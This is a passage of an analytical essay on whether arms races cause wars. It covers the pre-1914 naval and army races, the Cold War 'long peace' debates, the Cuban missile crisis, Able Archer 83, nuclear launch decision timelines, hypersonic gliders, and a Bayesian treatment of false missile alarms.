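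Echevarria says the naval race was over by the middle of 1913, a year before the war. This counts against the simplest version of the spiral theory, because the race ended without fighting. But it had lasting political effects. The historian Dirk Bönker argues in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-Online, 2015) that the race both resulted from the hostility between the two countries and helped shape it. The race may therefore have mattered most for how far the war spread (g in the formula), because Britain's entry brought in its navy and an empire on several continents.

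### Armies and timetables

As the naval race slowed, Germany returned to building up its army. Laws passed in 1912 and 1913 added 166,000 soldiers, while France lengthened military service and Russia planned a large expansion due to finish in 1917. France and Germany each overestimated the other's army, as the spiral theory would predict. Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) reports that in 1914 the Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

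The armies also depended on railway timetables. To mobilise, a government called up its reservists and moved them to the frontier in thousands of trains, on a schedule that staff officers had prepared years before. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, so it planned to send most of its army through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east before Russia finished its slower mobilisation. Each day that Russia mobilised while Germany waited made the plan less likely to work. Russia could mobilise and keep its troops at the frontier, but Germany's plan required it to attack almost at once.

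Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. That day the German emperor, Wilhelm II, asked to send the whole army east rather than attack in the west, hoping to keep France and Britain out of the war. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him it could not be done. Germany declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain entered the war the same day. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that mobilisation schedules had taken the decision away from the statesmen.

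But the timetables cannot explain the earlier decisions. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its full support against Serbia on 5 and 6 July, more than three weeks before Russia's general mobilisation. Austria-Hungary then chose to attack Serbia despite the risk of war with Russia. Even the rigid schedule was partly a choice, because in 1913 the German staff had stopped preparing its alternative plan for a war in the east.

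Historians disagree about how much the arms race before 1914 contributed to the First World War. Eric Brose, in 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (2014), judges that German fear of Russian armaments and British fear of the German fleet "contributed heavily" to the war's outbreak and spread. David Herrmann, in *The Arming of Europe and the Making of the First World War* (1996), goes further and suggests the war might not have happened if the Austrian archduke had been assassinated in 1904 or 1911 instead of 1914.

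Echevarria, by contrast, considers the race "less a cause than an effect". In his account, governments used armaments to intimidate their rivals, and the German army laws of 1912 and 1913 resulted at least as much from Germany's diplomatic defeats, especially over Morocco in 1911, as from worry about Russia.

These accounts can be reconciled. Echevarria explains why governments armed, and Herrmann explains why another crisis was so dangerous once they had. The great powers had avoided war with each other in crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 and over Bosnia in 1908–1909. Their quarrels explain why crises kept happening, while bigger armies and tight schedules help explain why they had so little time to stop the one in 1914. The deterrence theory explains this case less well, because all the main powers were heavily armed and none was deterred.

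The Second World War fits the spiral theory less well. Hitler came to power in 1933 already intending to conquer much of Europe, so mutual fear did not create the conflict. Yet Maiolo concludes that the arms race, though it did not cause the war by itself, determined when it began. World military spending tripled between 1933 and 1936, and Britain and France rearmed in the hope of deterring Germany. Instead, Hitler decided that he was losing the race and that waiting would only make things worse. Maiolo adds in History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* that refusing to race can be as hazardous as racing.

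### What can this say about nuclear powers?

Huntington, an American political scientist, listed 13 arms races between 1840 and his own time. Five ended in war, three ended in arms control agreements, four faded away, and the American-Soviet nuclear race was still going. By his dates, the races that ended in war lasted about 5 years on average, and those that faded away lasted 20. He concluded that war becomes less likely the longer a race lasts, and that races to build larger forces are more dangerous than races to develop new technology.

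On this reasoning, China's new missile silos should worry people more than hypersonic missiles. Schelling's arithmetic suggests nearly the reverse, because it makes accuracy more dangerous than the number of weapons. Huntington's list cannot settle the matter, since the five races that ended in war led to only two wars, the First and Second World Wars. War also cuts a race short, so short races would be correlated with war even if length had no effect on the risk.

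The statistical studies also have too few cases after 1945. There has arguably been no war between major powers since then, so no method could show that arms races made such wars more common. Suppose, to use an invented number, that nuclear powers in arms races have had 30 serious disputes without a war. If the disputes were independent, that would be strong evidence against the 26% rate in Sample's table. But the true rate could still be nearly 10%, and at that rate, one such dispute every five years would lead to about two wars per century on average.

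Most of the older studies measured arms races by military spending, which can miss a change in weapons that costs little compared with the whole budget. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) records when every state adopted each of 31 weapons technologies, including ballistic missiles. Researchers could use it to test Huntington's claim about races in technology. But they would still have no wars between major nuclear powers to study, and no record of disputes can show how likely a false alarm is to start such a war. How far the pattern from before 1945 applies now depends on what has kept the major powers from fighting each other since.

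## Why did the Cold War not become a global war?

From 1945 to 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in wars in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and elsewhere, and Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea. But the two countries never went to war with each other. In *The Long Peace* (1987), the American historian John Lewis Gaddis asked why. Critics objected to calling a period with so many wars a "peace", but according to E-International Relations, Gaddis meant that the international system had stayed stable, not that violence had stopped.

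Gaddis gave several reasons. A world with two dominant powers was simpler than Europe in 1914, when Germany felt it had to keep Austria-Hungary as an ally. Nuclear weapons made leaders more cautious. From the early 1960s, satellites let each side count the other's missiles, which made it harder to prepare a surprise attack and easier to check rumours. The rivals also came to respect unwritten rules, such as keeping their armies out of each other's sphere of influence. The United States stayed out when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

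Most of these conditions existed at the same time, so timing alone cannot show how much each one helped prevent a global war. A long peace also does not guarantee that peace will continue. Europe's great powers avoided war with each other for 43 years before 1914, without nuclear weapons.

### Were nuclear weapons necessary?

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the peace would probably have lasted without nuclear weapons. They could have prevented a third world war only if someone would otherwise have started one, and Mueller saw little sign of that. The Second World War had already killed some 50 million people, and the only two countries able to start another were its biggest winners. Soviet leaders preferred revolution and subversion to open conquest. Both sides also expected a small war to grow into a huge one, whereas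 the leaders who started the world wars had hoped for short ones.

Soviet leaders also knew how much American industry could produce. While fighting Germany and Japan, the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and more combat vehicles than Germany had in 1939. Even if Soviet troops had overrun Western Europe, they could not have stopped American factories from supplying a long war to take it back. Mueller compared a nuclear world war to jumping from the 50th floor and a conventional one to jumping from the 5th. The first is more frightening, but anyone fairly content with life will avoid both.

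Mueller's best example is Korea. Stalin at least acquiesced in North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, even though the United States had far more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union. Mueller thinks Moscow learned from the American decision to fight back not to try anything similar again, and would have learned this even without the bomb.

Robert Jervis replied in the same issue of the journal, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, that Mueller underrated how different a nuclear war would be from a conventional one. The Second World War destroyed the German, Italian and Japanese regimes, but most of their people survived and many later prospered. The winners did better still, and Jervis suggested that the Russians might consider their victory worth the losses. A government planning a conventional war can therefore hope to be on the winning side, or to win quickly, as Germany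 did in 1940. If the war goes badly, it can ask for terms. An all-out nuclear war could destroy both countries within hours, leaving no time to bargain.

Joseph Nye, writing for Project Syndicate (2014), compared nuclear weapons to a crystal ball because they let leaders foresee the destruction a war would cause. In his view, the emperors of 1914 might have been more careful if they had seen their empires in ruins in 1918.

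We cannot observe a Cold War without nuclear weapons, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* notes that Mueller's claim that they were not what prevented a world war cannot be proven either way. In the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller makes the same objection to his critics' view, calling the belief that deterrence prevented a world war "just a story". Jervis has the stronger argument on one point, which is that the horror of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller replies that Germany and Japan wanted more territory in the 1930s, while the two superpowers were satisfied after 1945. His explanation therefore depends on the major powers staying satisfied. He accepted that nuclear weapons might help to prevent war if another Hitler came to power, if a huge crisis broke out in a place vital to both sides,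 or if a government became desperate about losing an arms race.

### The German question

By 1945 the Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe, and the United States and its allies controlled the West. The historian Marc Trachtenberg begins *A Constructed Peace* (1999) by asking why there was any danger of war if neither side would fight to change that division.

His answer was Germany. The Soviet Union, which had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, feared a strong West Germany, especially one with its own nuclear weapons. But the Western allies needed West German soldiers. Moscow could apply pressure through West Berlin, a Western outpost about 100 miles inside East Germany. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began demanding that Western troops leave the city.

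In the Texas National Security Review's podcast interview *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, Gavin explains how the German question shaped American war plans. The United States could withdraw and let Germany reunify, send some 90 divisions to match the Soviet army, let West Germany build nuclear weapons, or defend West Germany with American ones. To stop nuclear weapons from spreading, it chose the last option. West Germans did not want those weapons to explode on their own soil, so the plans called for using them first, against the forces of the Soviet Union and its allies as they gathered further east.

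The superpowers reached an understanding in 1963. The United States agreed to keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union stopped demanding changes in West Berlin. The timing is Trachtenberg's best evidence that a stable nuclear balance did not produce good relations. Relations improved while the United States had a large nuclear advantage, then worsened in the later 1970s, after the two sides had become roughly equal and signed treaties to limit their forces.

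However, a settlement reached in 1963 cannot explain why the superpowers avoided fighting each other openly during the previous 18 years, which included two Berlin crises, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis. Fear of nuclear war may also have helped persuade both sides to settle. Trachtenberg himself came to give the military balance more weight in explaining the early years. In *My Story*, Trachtenberg (2021) recalls that he had doubted political scientists who said governments act on temporary military advantages. His own research on 1945 to 1952, when some Americans wanted a preventive war, convinced him they were right.

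### Schelling's theory and American policy

According to Schelling's theory, the Cold War became more stable once both sides could retaliate after a nuclear first strike, and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences made retaliation more certain. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a reassessment of Schelling, Gavin questions whether the United States ever wanted this kind of stability and whether that stability kept the peace.

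Gavin's most striking evidence is a memo Schelling wrote for President Kennedy in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Western troops could not hold West Berlin against a Soviet attack, and a threat to destroy the Soviet Union over one city was hard to believe. As Arms Control Wonk (2017) puts it, with only modest exaggeration, the classic American writing on deterrence was about nothing but this problem. Schelling proposed using a few nuclear weapons as a message to frighten Soviet leaders into backing down, and he considered destroying the target "incidental".

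Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, saw the flaw in using nuclear weapons to send messages. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided to seize the advantage with a massive first strike. In the same year, Schelling and Morton Halperin published a book on how arms control could reduce the risk of a war that neither side wanted. Gavin argues that Schelling wanted both to remove the danger of losing control and to exploit it.

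American governments had a similar conflict of aims. After signing the 1972 treaties, they spent heavily on weapons suited to destroying Soviet forces, such as the accurate MX and Trident D-5 missiles. President Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the theory behind the treaties. From the late 1970s, Moscow aimed a new medium-range missile, the SS-20, at Western Europe. It was mobile and therefore hard to destroy, which should have made it stabilising, but its arrival set off the last major superpower crisis of the Cold War.

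All this is strong evidence of what Washington wanted but weaker evidence of what kept the peace, because leaders can dislike being vulnerable and still be restrained by it. In Gavin's own account of 1961, the prospect that one nuclear explosion would lead to thousands made Kennedy unlikely to order the first. This was deterrence, even if nobody in Washington had planned it. Gavin also grants in the interview that Schelling's ideas helped the two governments see a shared interest in limiting their weapons.

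### Was retaliation ever certain?

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long doubt that the balance was as secure as the theory assumes. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), they describe how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines with attack submarines and sea-floor microphones, and worked on ways to find mobile missiles on land. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), they argue that Soviet leaders took this threat seriously and were not confident that they could always retaliate.

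A leader considering a first strike has to worry about the weapons the strike would miss. In 1990 the Soviet Union declared about 10,300 deployed long-range warheads. An attack that destroyed 95% of them would have left about 515. According to *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025), the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated in 1964 that about 400 nuclear weapons could kill a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. This is only a rough guide to what 515 Soviet warheads could have done to the United States, since the two countries and their weapons differed. Still, even if Soviet planners had good reason to fear for their forces, no American president could have attacked them safely.

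If Green and Long are right, peace did not require both sides to feel secure. The chance of Soviet retaliation was enough to make American leaders careful, while Soviet leaders had reason to keep building weapons and keep them ready to fire.

### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of much of the United States. The United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000, according to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. Kennedy agreed with McNamara that the missiles did not change the military balance. But he had publicly warned Moscow not to send them, and he regretted the warning. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told his advisers that day. He thought the warning had made it riskier to do nothing.

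The heads of the American armed forces unanimously recommended attacking Cuba. The Los Angeles Times' *100 years after World War I, what have we learned?* (2014) says that Kennedy was wary partly because he had just read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began. Allison's *Just How Likely Is Another World War?* (2014) says that Kennedy changed what he was inclined to do at several points to avoid repeating the mistakes of 1914.

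Secrecy gave Kennedy and his advisers six days to argue privately before he spoke on television on 22 October and announced a naval blockade as a first step. Nothing would happen until Soviet ships reached the blockade, so Khrushchev had several days to turn them back. Unlike Germany's leaders in August 1914, Kennedy had a military option that allowed him to wait. But the delay also gave Soviet crews more time to work on the missile bases in Cuba, which they were rushing to finish.

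The crisis ended on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Meanwhile, both leaders had been losing control of events. On 25 October a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for a human intruder. The alarm spread to other bases, and in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, signalling to pilots that nuclear war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

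Saturday 27 October 1962 was the worst day of the Cuban missile crisis. An American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Near Cuba, American forces dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to use the torpedo, and another officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The next morning a test tape made radar operators in New Jersey think that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida.

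The Americans had also underestimated the forces an invasion would meet. They believed there were 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were about 40,000, and they missed the short-range nuclear weapons already there. McNamara learned this at a conference in Havana in 1992, where he put the chance that an invasion would have started a nuclear war at 99%. That figure is probably too high, because on 27 October Moscow had ordered its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission, though it relied on him to obey.

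The United States had nine times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev still sent missiles to Cuba, and Kennedy was not confident enough to attack them. So the exact balance seems to have mattered less than the possibility that even a few weapons would get through. Mueller could respond that Khrushchev was thinking as much about the two world wars as about nuclear weapons, and Gavin and Trachtenberg could point out that a political deal ended the crisis.

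During the Cuban missile crisis, Schelling expected the Soviets to be humiliated and could not understand why Kennedy's circle was so anxious. In his theory, a government could raise or lower the risk of war to put pressure on a rival. But Katzenstein, drawing on James Blight's work, argues that by the end of the crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev feared an accidental war more than they feared each other, and that this shared fear led them to settle.

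### How much was luck?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan used archival records of such incidents to compare two theories. According to the first, a well-run organisation can handle dangerous technology reliably if it trains its people and builds in backups. According to the second, accidents are bound to happen in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Sagan found evidence for both but preferred the second, mainly because the organisations in charge of nuclear weapons resisted learning from their mistakes.

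In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them failed, and only a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. The same type of switch failed more than 20 times over the next two decades. After an explosion, officials would have had to work out very quickly whether the Soviet Union had attacked, though war would not necessarily have followed. Discipline was poor elsewhere too, and for almost 20 years the launch code for America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros.

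In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), Benoît Pelopidas argues that officials and researchers are too confident that leaders can control a nuclear crisis, because they take good outcomes as proof of good management. Even Schelling allowed for luck in his Nobel lecture, where he called 60 years without nuclear use either a "stunning achievement" or "stunning good fortune" (quoted in Womack, *Contra Schelling*, 2025).

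If the Cold War had included ten incidents, each with a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of surviving all ten would have been about 60%. Since the world would probably have survived even that dangerous a history, its survival alone is weak evidence that the Cold War was safe.

But luck is only part of the explanation. The officer in Wisconsin, Arkhipov, and Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed a false missile warning in 1983, all had reason to fear the consequences of a mistake. People who know that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe are more likely to look for an innocent explanation when they see signs of an attack. To that extent deterrence made accidents less dangerous, but it also required keeping forces on alert, and many of the accidents happened in those forces.

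### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with Moscow were very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to send new Pershing II missiles to West Germany. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence had also been looking for signs of preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, under Project RYaN.

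Many accounts say that Soviet leaders suspected the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain, described urgent messages from Moscow about a supposed American alert. The Soviet Union also raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. In 1990 the American president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, saw signs of the Soviet alert but decided not to raise the readiness of his own forces. Katzenstein credits Perroots's instinct with helping to defuse a potentially dangerous escalation.

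The historian Simon Miles rejects this story in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using archives from former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, he found that Project RYaN was far from operational in November 1983, so it could hardly have brought Moscow close to war. He also found that the Pact's observers followed the exercise calmly.

Miles has the better evidence on RYaN and on how the alliance as a whole reacted. The aircraft alert suggests that some commanders were worried, but such alerts are a normal precaution and do not show that anyone in Moscow was planning to attack. Key records of the Soviet leadership and general staff remain closed, so the question is not fully settled. On present evidence, the Cuban missile crisis came much closer to war than Able Archer did.

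Perroots's choice still mattered. If he had answered the Soviet alert with one of his own, Soviet commanders would have had a real alert to worry about, and the kind of spiral Schelling modelled could have begun. There was also less to fight about than in 1962. Neither government had given the other a deadline or demanded a concession, so both could let the exercise end.

### What this implies for the present race

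These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the formula D × w × g + f. Political settlements mainly affect how many serious crises there are (D). Deterrence mainly affects whether a crisis turns into fighting (w) and how far the fighting spreads (g). Luck matters most for accidents, both during a crisis and outside one (f).

| Explanation | What kept the peace | Prediction for the present race |
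|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | Leaders could not expect to win a nuclear war | Risk stays low unless new weapons threaten the ability to retaliate |
| Satisfied powers | Neither superpower had much to gain from a world war | Risk rises if a major power badly wants to change borders, whatever its weapons |
| Political settlement | The superpowers settled the German question | Risk depends mainly on disputes such as those over Taiwan and Ukraine |
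| Insecure balance | Leaders held back even though retaliation was uncertain | Better tracking and accuracy lead the weaker side to build more weapons and keep them readier |
| Luck | People caught errors in time | More complicated forces and more crises mean more chances for a fatal error |

Mueller's theory suggests that today's politics are more worrying than hypersonic missiles or AI, since he expected weapons to have little effect on whether wars start. Neither Russia nor China is satisfied in the way that he thought the Soviet Union was. Russia has invaded Ukraine to change a border by force, and China wants to bring Taiwan under its rule.

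Trachtenberg's explanation points to the same places. Taiwan resembles West Berlin in some ways. It is close to America's rival and far from America, and allies would see its loss as a test of American promises. The bargain of 1963 worked because both superpowers could accept a divided Germany. A similar bargain over Taiwan would be harder to keep, because China regards the island's separation as temporary.

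Gavin is more hopeful. In the interview, he says that the United States and China are less hostile to each other than the United States and the Soviet Union were when they began to cooperate on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. He does not expect the United States and China to resolve their dispute over Taiwan, but he thinks they could agree to limit dangerous technologies.

According to Womack, threats also work less well than they did in Schelling's day. Schelling assumed that each superpower led its own camp and that security mattered more than trade. Today the United States and China depend on many of the same trading partners, and smaller countries are freer to make their own choices. This may make a global war more costly to start, but trade with Europe did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

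Green and Long's work is most troubling for China. The attack that would have left the Soviet Union with 515 warheads in 1990 would leave China with 31 today, even if all 620 of its warheads were available for use. Those 31 could still kill millions of people, and their launchers might be impossible to find. But Chinese planners have much less room for error than Soviet planners had, which gives them a reason to build more missiles and prepare to fire them on warning.

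## How much has decision time shrunk, and does that matter?

A country that plans to fire its missiles on warning has to detect an attack, check the report, choose a response and send out the order before the enemy's warheads land. Decision time is the minutes leaders have to choose a response after officers have assessed and reported the attack and before orders must go out. Many people expect hypersonic weapons to shorten it. Tracy (2021), in *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race*, quotes one warning that a country under attack would have too little time to confirm what was coming, "let alone to decide how to respond".

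### The first half hour

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives one of the most detailed public timelines of the American process. Blair, a former launch officer for America's land-based Minuteman missiles, begins the timeline when Russia launches its missiles. About a minute later, an infrared satellite detects the rockets' hot exhaust. By minute 4, early-warning teams have to report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles are heading for North America. War on the Rocks puts the time for a single operator to evaluate and report a warning at less than two minutes.

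If confidence is medium or high, staff use minutes 4 to 9 to reach the president and connect whichever advisers they can find. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the call would include the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. They can advise, but only the president can order a launch. Blair says senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and real alerts.

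The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to explain the threat, the possible responses and how many people each would kill. The president can deliberate until about minute 17. Between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and confirm the attack. Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity with a code and sends an order about half as long as a tweet. Missile crews verify it, unlock their missiles and fire them over about five minutes. They finish at about minute 27, when the first Russian warheads land.

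On this timeline, the president has about seven minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. Neither figure comes from a real attack, and the difference depends on how quickly everyone else involved acts.

In Blair's version, the other steps take about 20 minutes, ten before the president's choice and ten after it. If the missiles arrived five minutes sooner and those steps took just as long, flight time would fall by 19%, from 27 minutes to 22, but decision time would fall by 71%, from seven minutes to two. So if hypersonic weapons shortened flight time by a few minutes, it could matter a great deal.

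### Hours, then minutes

Blair's timeline also gives flight times for bombers, intercontinental missiles and long-range submarine missiles. The Pershing II, which the United States deployed in West Germany in 1983, had a range of about 1,800 km. A ballistic missile on its most efficient path needs about 11 minutes to fly that far, whether launched from a truck in Germany or a submarine off the American coast.

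*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) uses flight-test data from an American prototype glider. In its example, the weapon starts to glide 10 minutes after launch, when it has covered 3,100 km and is moving at 6.1 km per second. Air resistance then slows it, so it averages about 5 km per second and covers the remaining 5,000 km to the target in about 17 minutes. The whole flight takes about 27 minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a Congressional Budget Office estimate that hypersonic missiles meant for regional wars would take 15 to 30 minutes to strike a target thousands of miles away.

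| Weapon | In service from | Time from launch to target |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range bomber | late 1940s | 8–12 hours |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1959 | 27–30 minutes |
| Submarine missile, long range | 1970s | 15–20 minutes |
| Submarine missile from 1,800 km away | 1960s | about 11 minutes |
| Pershing II at full range | 1983 | about 11 minutes |
| Intercontinental glider | 2019 | about 27 minutes |
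| Regional hypersonic missile | about 2019 | 15–30 minutes |

A bomber takes about ten hours to reach its target. Intercontinental missiles cut that to about half an hour, and missiles fired from closer in cut it to about 11 minutes. These times are 95% and 98% shorter than a bomber's. Both reductions had happened by 1983.

Hypersonic gliders have not shortened decision time further. Tracy and Wright found that a glider takes longer to arrive than a ballistic missile flown on a low path by the same rocket, and only modestly less time than one on the usual high path. A glider that starts at 6 km per second loses half its speed over 6,000 km, whereas a ballistic warhead spends most of its flight in space, where no air slows it. Defense officials say that classified data show better performance, as Tracy acknowledges. But even if the glider in the example lost no speed, it would arrive in about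 24 minutes, more than twice the time a missile from a nearby submarine would take.

American leaders had more warning of an intercontinental missile attack in 1980 than in 1960, although the missiles were no slower. When the first of these missiles entered service, the United States had no radar that could reliably detect them in flight. Its Bomb Alarm System could only report nuclear explosions after they happened. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a group that publishes declassified documents, new radars gave about 15 minutes' warning in the early 1960s, and infrared satellites extended that to nearly the whole flight in the early 1970s.

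Soviet submarine missiles then removed some of that time. In a 1968 history, the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning of an attack was the best military answer to these missiles. Robert McNamara had hated the idea. A witness recalled him telling a general that while he was defense secretary the United States "would never launch on warning", even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

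By 1979 the option was in the American war plan anyway. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, wanted to remove it, arguing that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied. The Reagan administration kept the option but made it policy not to rely on it, so that Soviet planners could never be sure what the United States would do. The short decision times in the present arms race, and the plans built around them, date from the last one.

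### Where gliders do cost time

A glider does shorten the warning from ground-based radar. Radar beams travel in roughly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. An object at height *h* comes over the horizon at a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. A glider at 40 km therefore comes into view about 700 km away, and at 3 km per second it covers that distance in about four minutes. An ordinary intercontinental warhead climbs above 1,000 km, so radar can detect it from thousands of kilometres away, about 15 minutes before it lands.

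Infrared satellites can still detect the launch, because a glider starts on the same kind of large rocket as a ballistic missile. The glider also gets very hot. Tracy and Wright calculated that the older American warning satellites could detect a fast glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and newer satellites for almost all of it. Candler and Leyva, two aerospace engineers, dispute this and find inconsistencies in the assumptions behind it. Their objection concerns only the glider, and the first alarm comes from detecting the rocket, so it should come about as early as before.

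A glider would delay the second alarm, which comes from radar. American procedure requires confirmation from "two independent information sources using different physical principles", typically an infrared satellite and a radar, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019). Congress requested the study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. On Blair's timeline, radar confirms an attack while the president is deliberating. A glider that landed at minute 27 would come over the radar's horizon at about minute 23, several minutes after the order had to go out. The president would still have seven minutes to decide, but without radar confirmation.

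This gap matters little for the attack that American planners fear most, a strike on hundreds of missile silos. Russia would need hundreds of warheads for that, and it has armed only two regiments with Avangard gliders. Most of the warheads would arrive on ballistic missiles, which radar would detect at the usual time. The gap matters more for a small strike, such as one on a few command centres or radars, and it could grow if Russia or China built many more long-range gliders.

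### How much should leaders believe an alarm?

The value of a second sensor depends on how likely an attack was before the first alarm. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows by how much. Take an invented sensor that catches 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm in every 1,000 checks. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the chance afterwards is

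**0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))**

Suppose *p* is one in a million in calm times. A billion checks would include 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would catch 990 of them but also raise about a million false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real, even though the sensor is right 99.9% of the time when there is no attack.

Now suppose a crisis has raised *p* to one in 100. In 100,000 checks, there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would again catch 990 but raise only 99 false alarms, so an alarm would now mean a 91% chance of attack. The table adds a second sensor that is just as good and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

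| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | If the second sensor stays silent | If the second sensor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 0.001% | about 50% |
| One in 100 | 91% | 9% | 99.99% |

A few more minutes to check an alarm against a second sensor matter most when leaders already expect an attack. In calm times they have good reason to disbelieve a single alarm even without a second sensor, but in a crisis the same alarm looks convincing until the second sensor fails to confirm it. A hypersonic glider leaves less time for that check because ground-based radar detects it later than a ballistic missile.

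One in 100 is a very high figure, though, because *p* is the chance that an attack is under way at the moment of the check. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack during a day of grave crisis, and the sensor makes 144 checks, one every ten minutes. The chance at any one check is about one in 14,400, so a single alarm raises the chance of attack to 6%, not 91%. It can therefore be right to doubt an alarm even in a grave crisis, though a frightened leader may not do this calculation.

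A second sensor also helps only if it works, and Chambers and colleagues warn that a conventional war could damage or destroy warning sensors. If the second sensor in the crisis example has a 50% chance of being out of action, and nobody can tell whether it is, then its detecting nothing lowers the estimated chance of attack only from 91% to about 83%. Attacks on radars and satellites could thus make a false alarm more dangerous even if missile flight times stayed the same.

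### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded a test scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

On 3 June 1980, displays again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. As before, the sensors showed nothing, and the displays at different command centres did not match. A faulty computer chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos in routine test messages that should have reported zero missiles.

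In both cases the error was in the computers between the sensors and the screens. Two command centres showed the same attack in 1979 because they were using the same bad data, so one display did not confirm the other. Checking the sensors helped because their readings had not yet passed through those computers.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss, because the satellite system itself was wrong. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused it to report one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Serpukhov-15 warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Chatham House (2022) uses the case to examine how officers combine information and intuition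 when judging a warning.

Petrov's first reason for doubting the alarm was sound. A disarming attack would have needed hundreds of missiles, so a report of five was better explained by a fault than by a real attack. But relations with Washington were terrible that month, and another officer might have thought an attack more likely than Petrov did even before the alarm.

Chambers and colleagues say that officers have identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision about using nuclear weapons. The nearest exception may be from January 1995, when Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile launched from a submarine. The alert reportedly reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the operators saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

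The checks have worked, but mostly in peacetime and with sensors that nobody was attacking, so we cannot tell from that record how well they would work during a war. Chambers and colleagues think a massive American launch against a threat that does not exist is extremely unlikely. They worry more about a president already in a conflict who has a few minutes to decide and misreads what the enemy has done or how it will respond.

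### Judgement in a hurry

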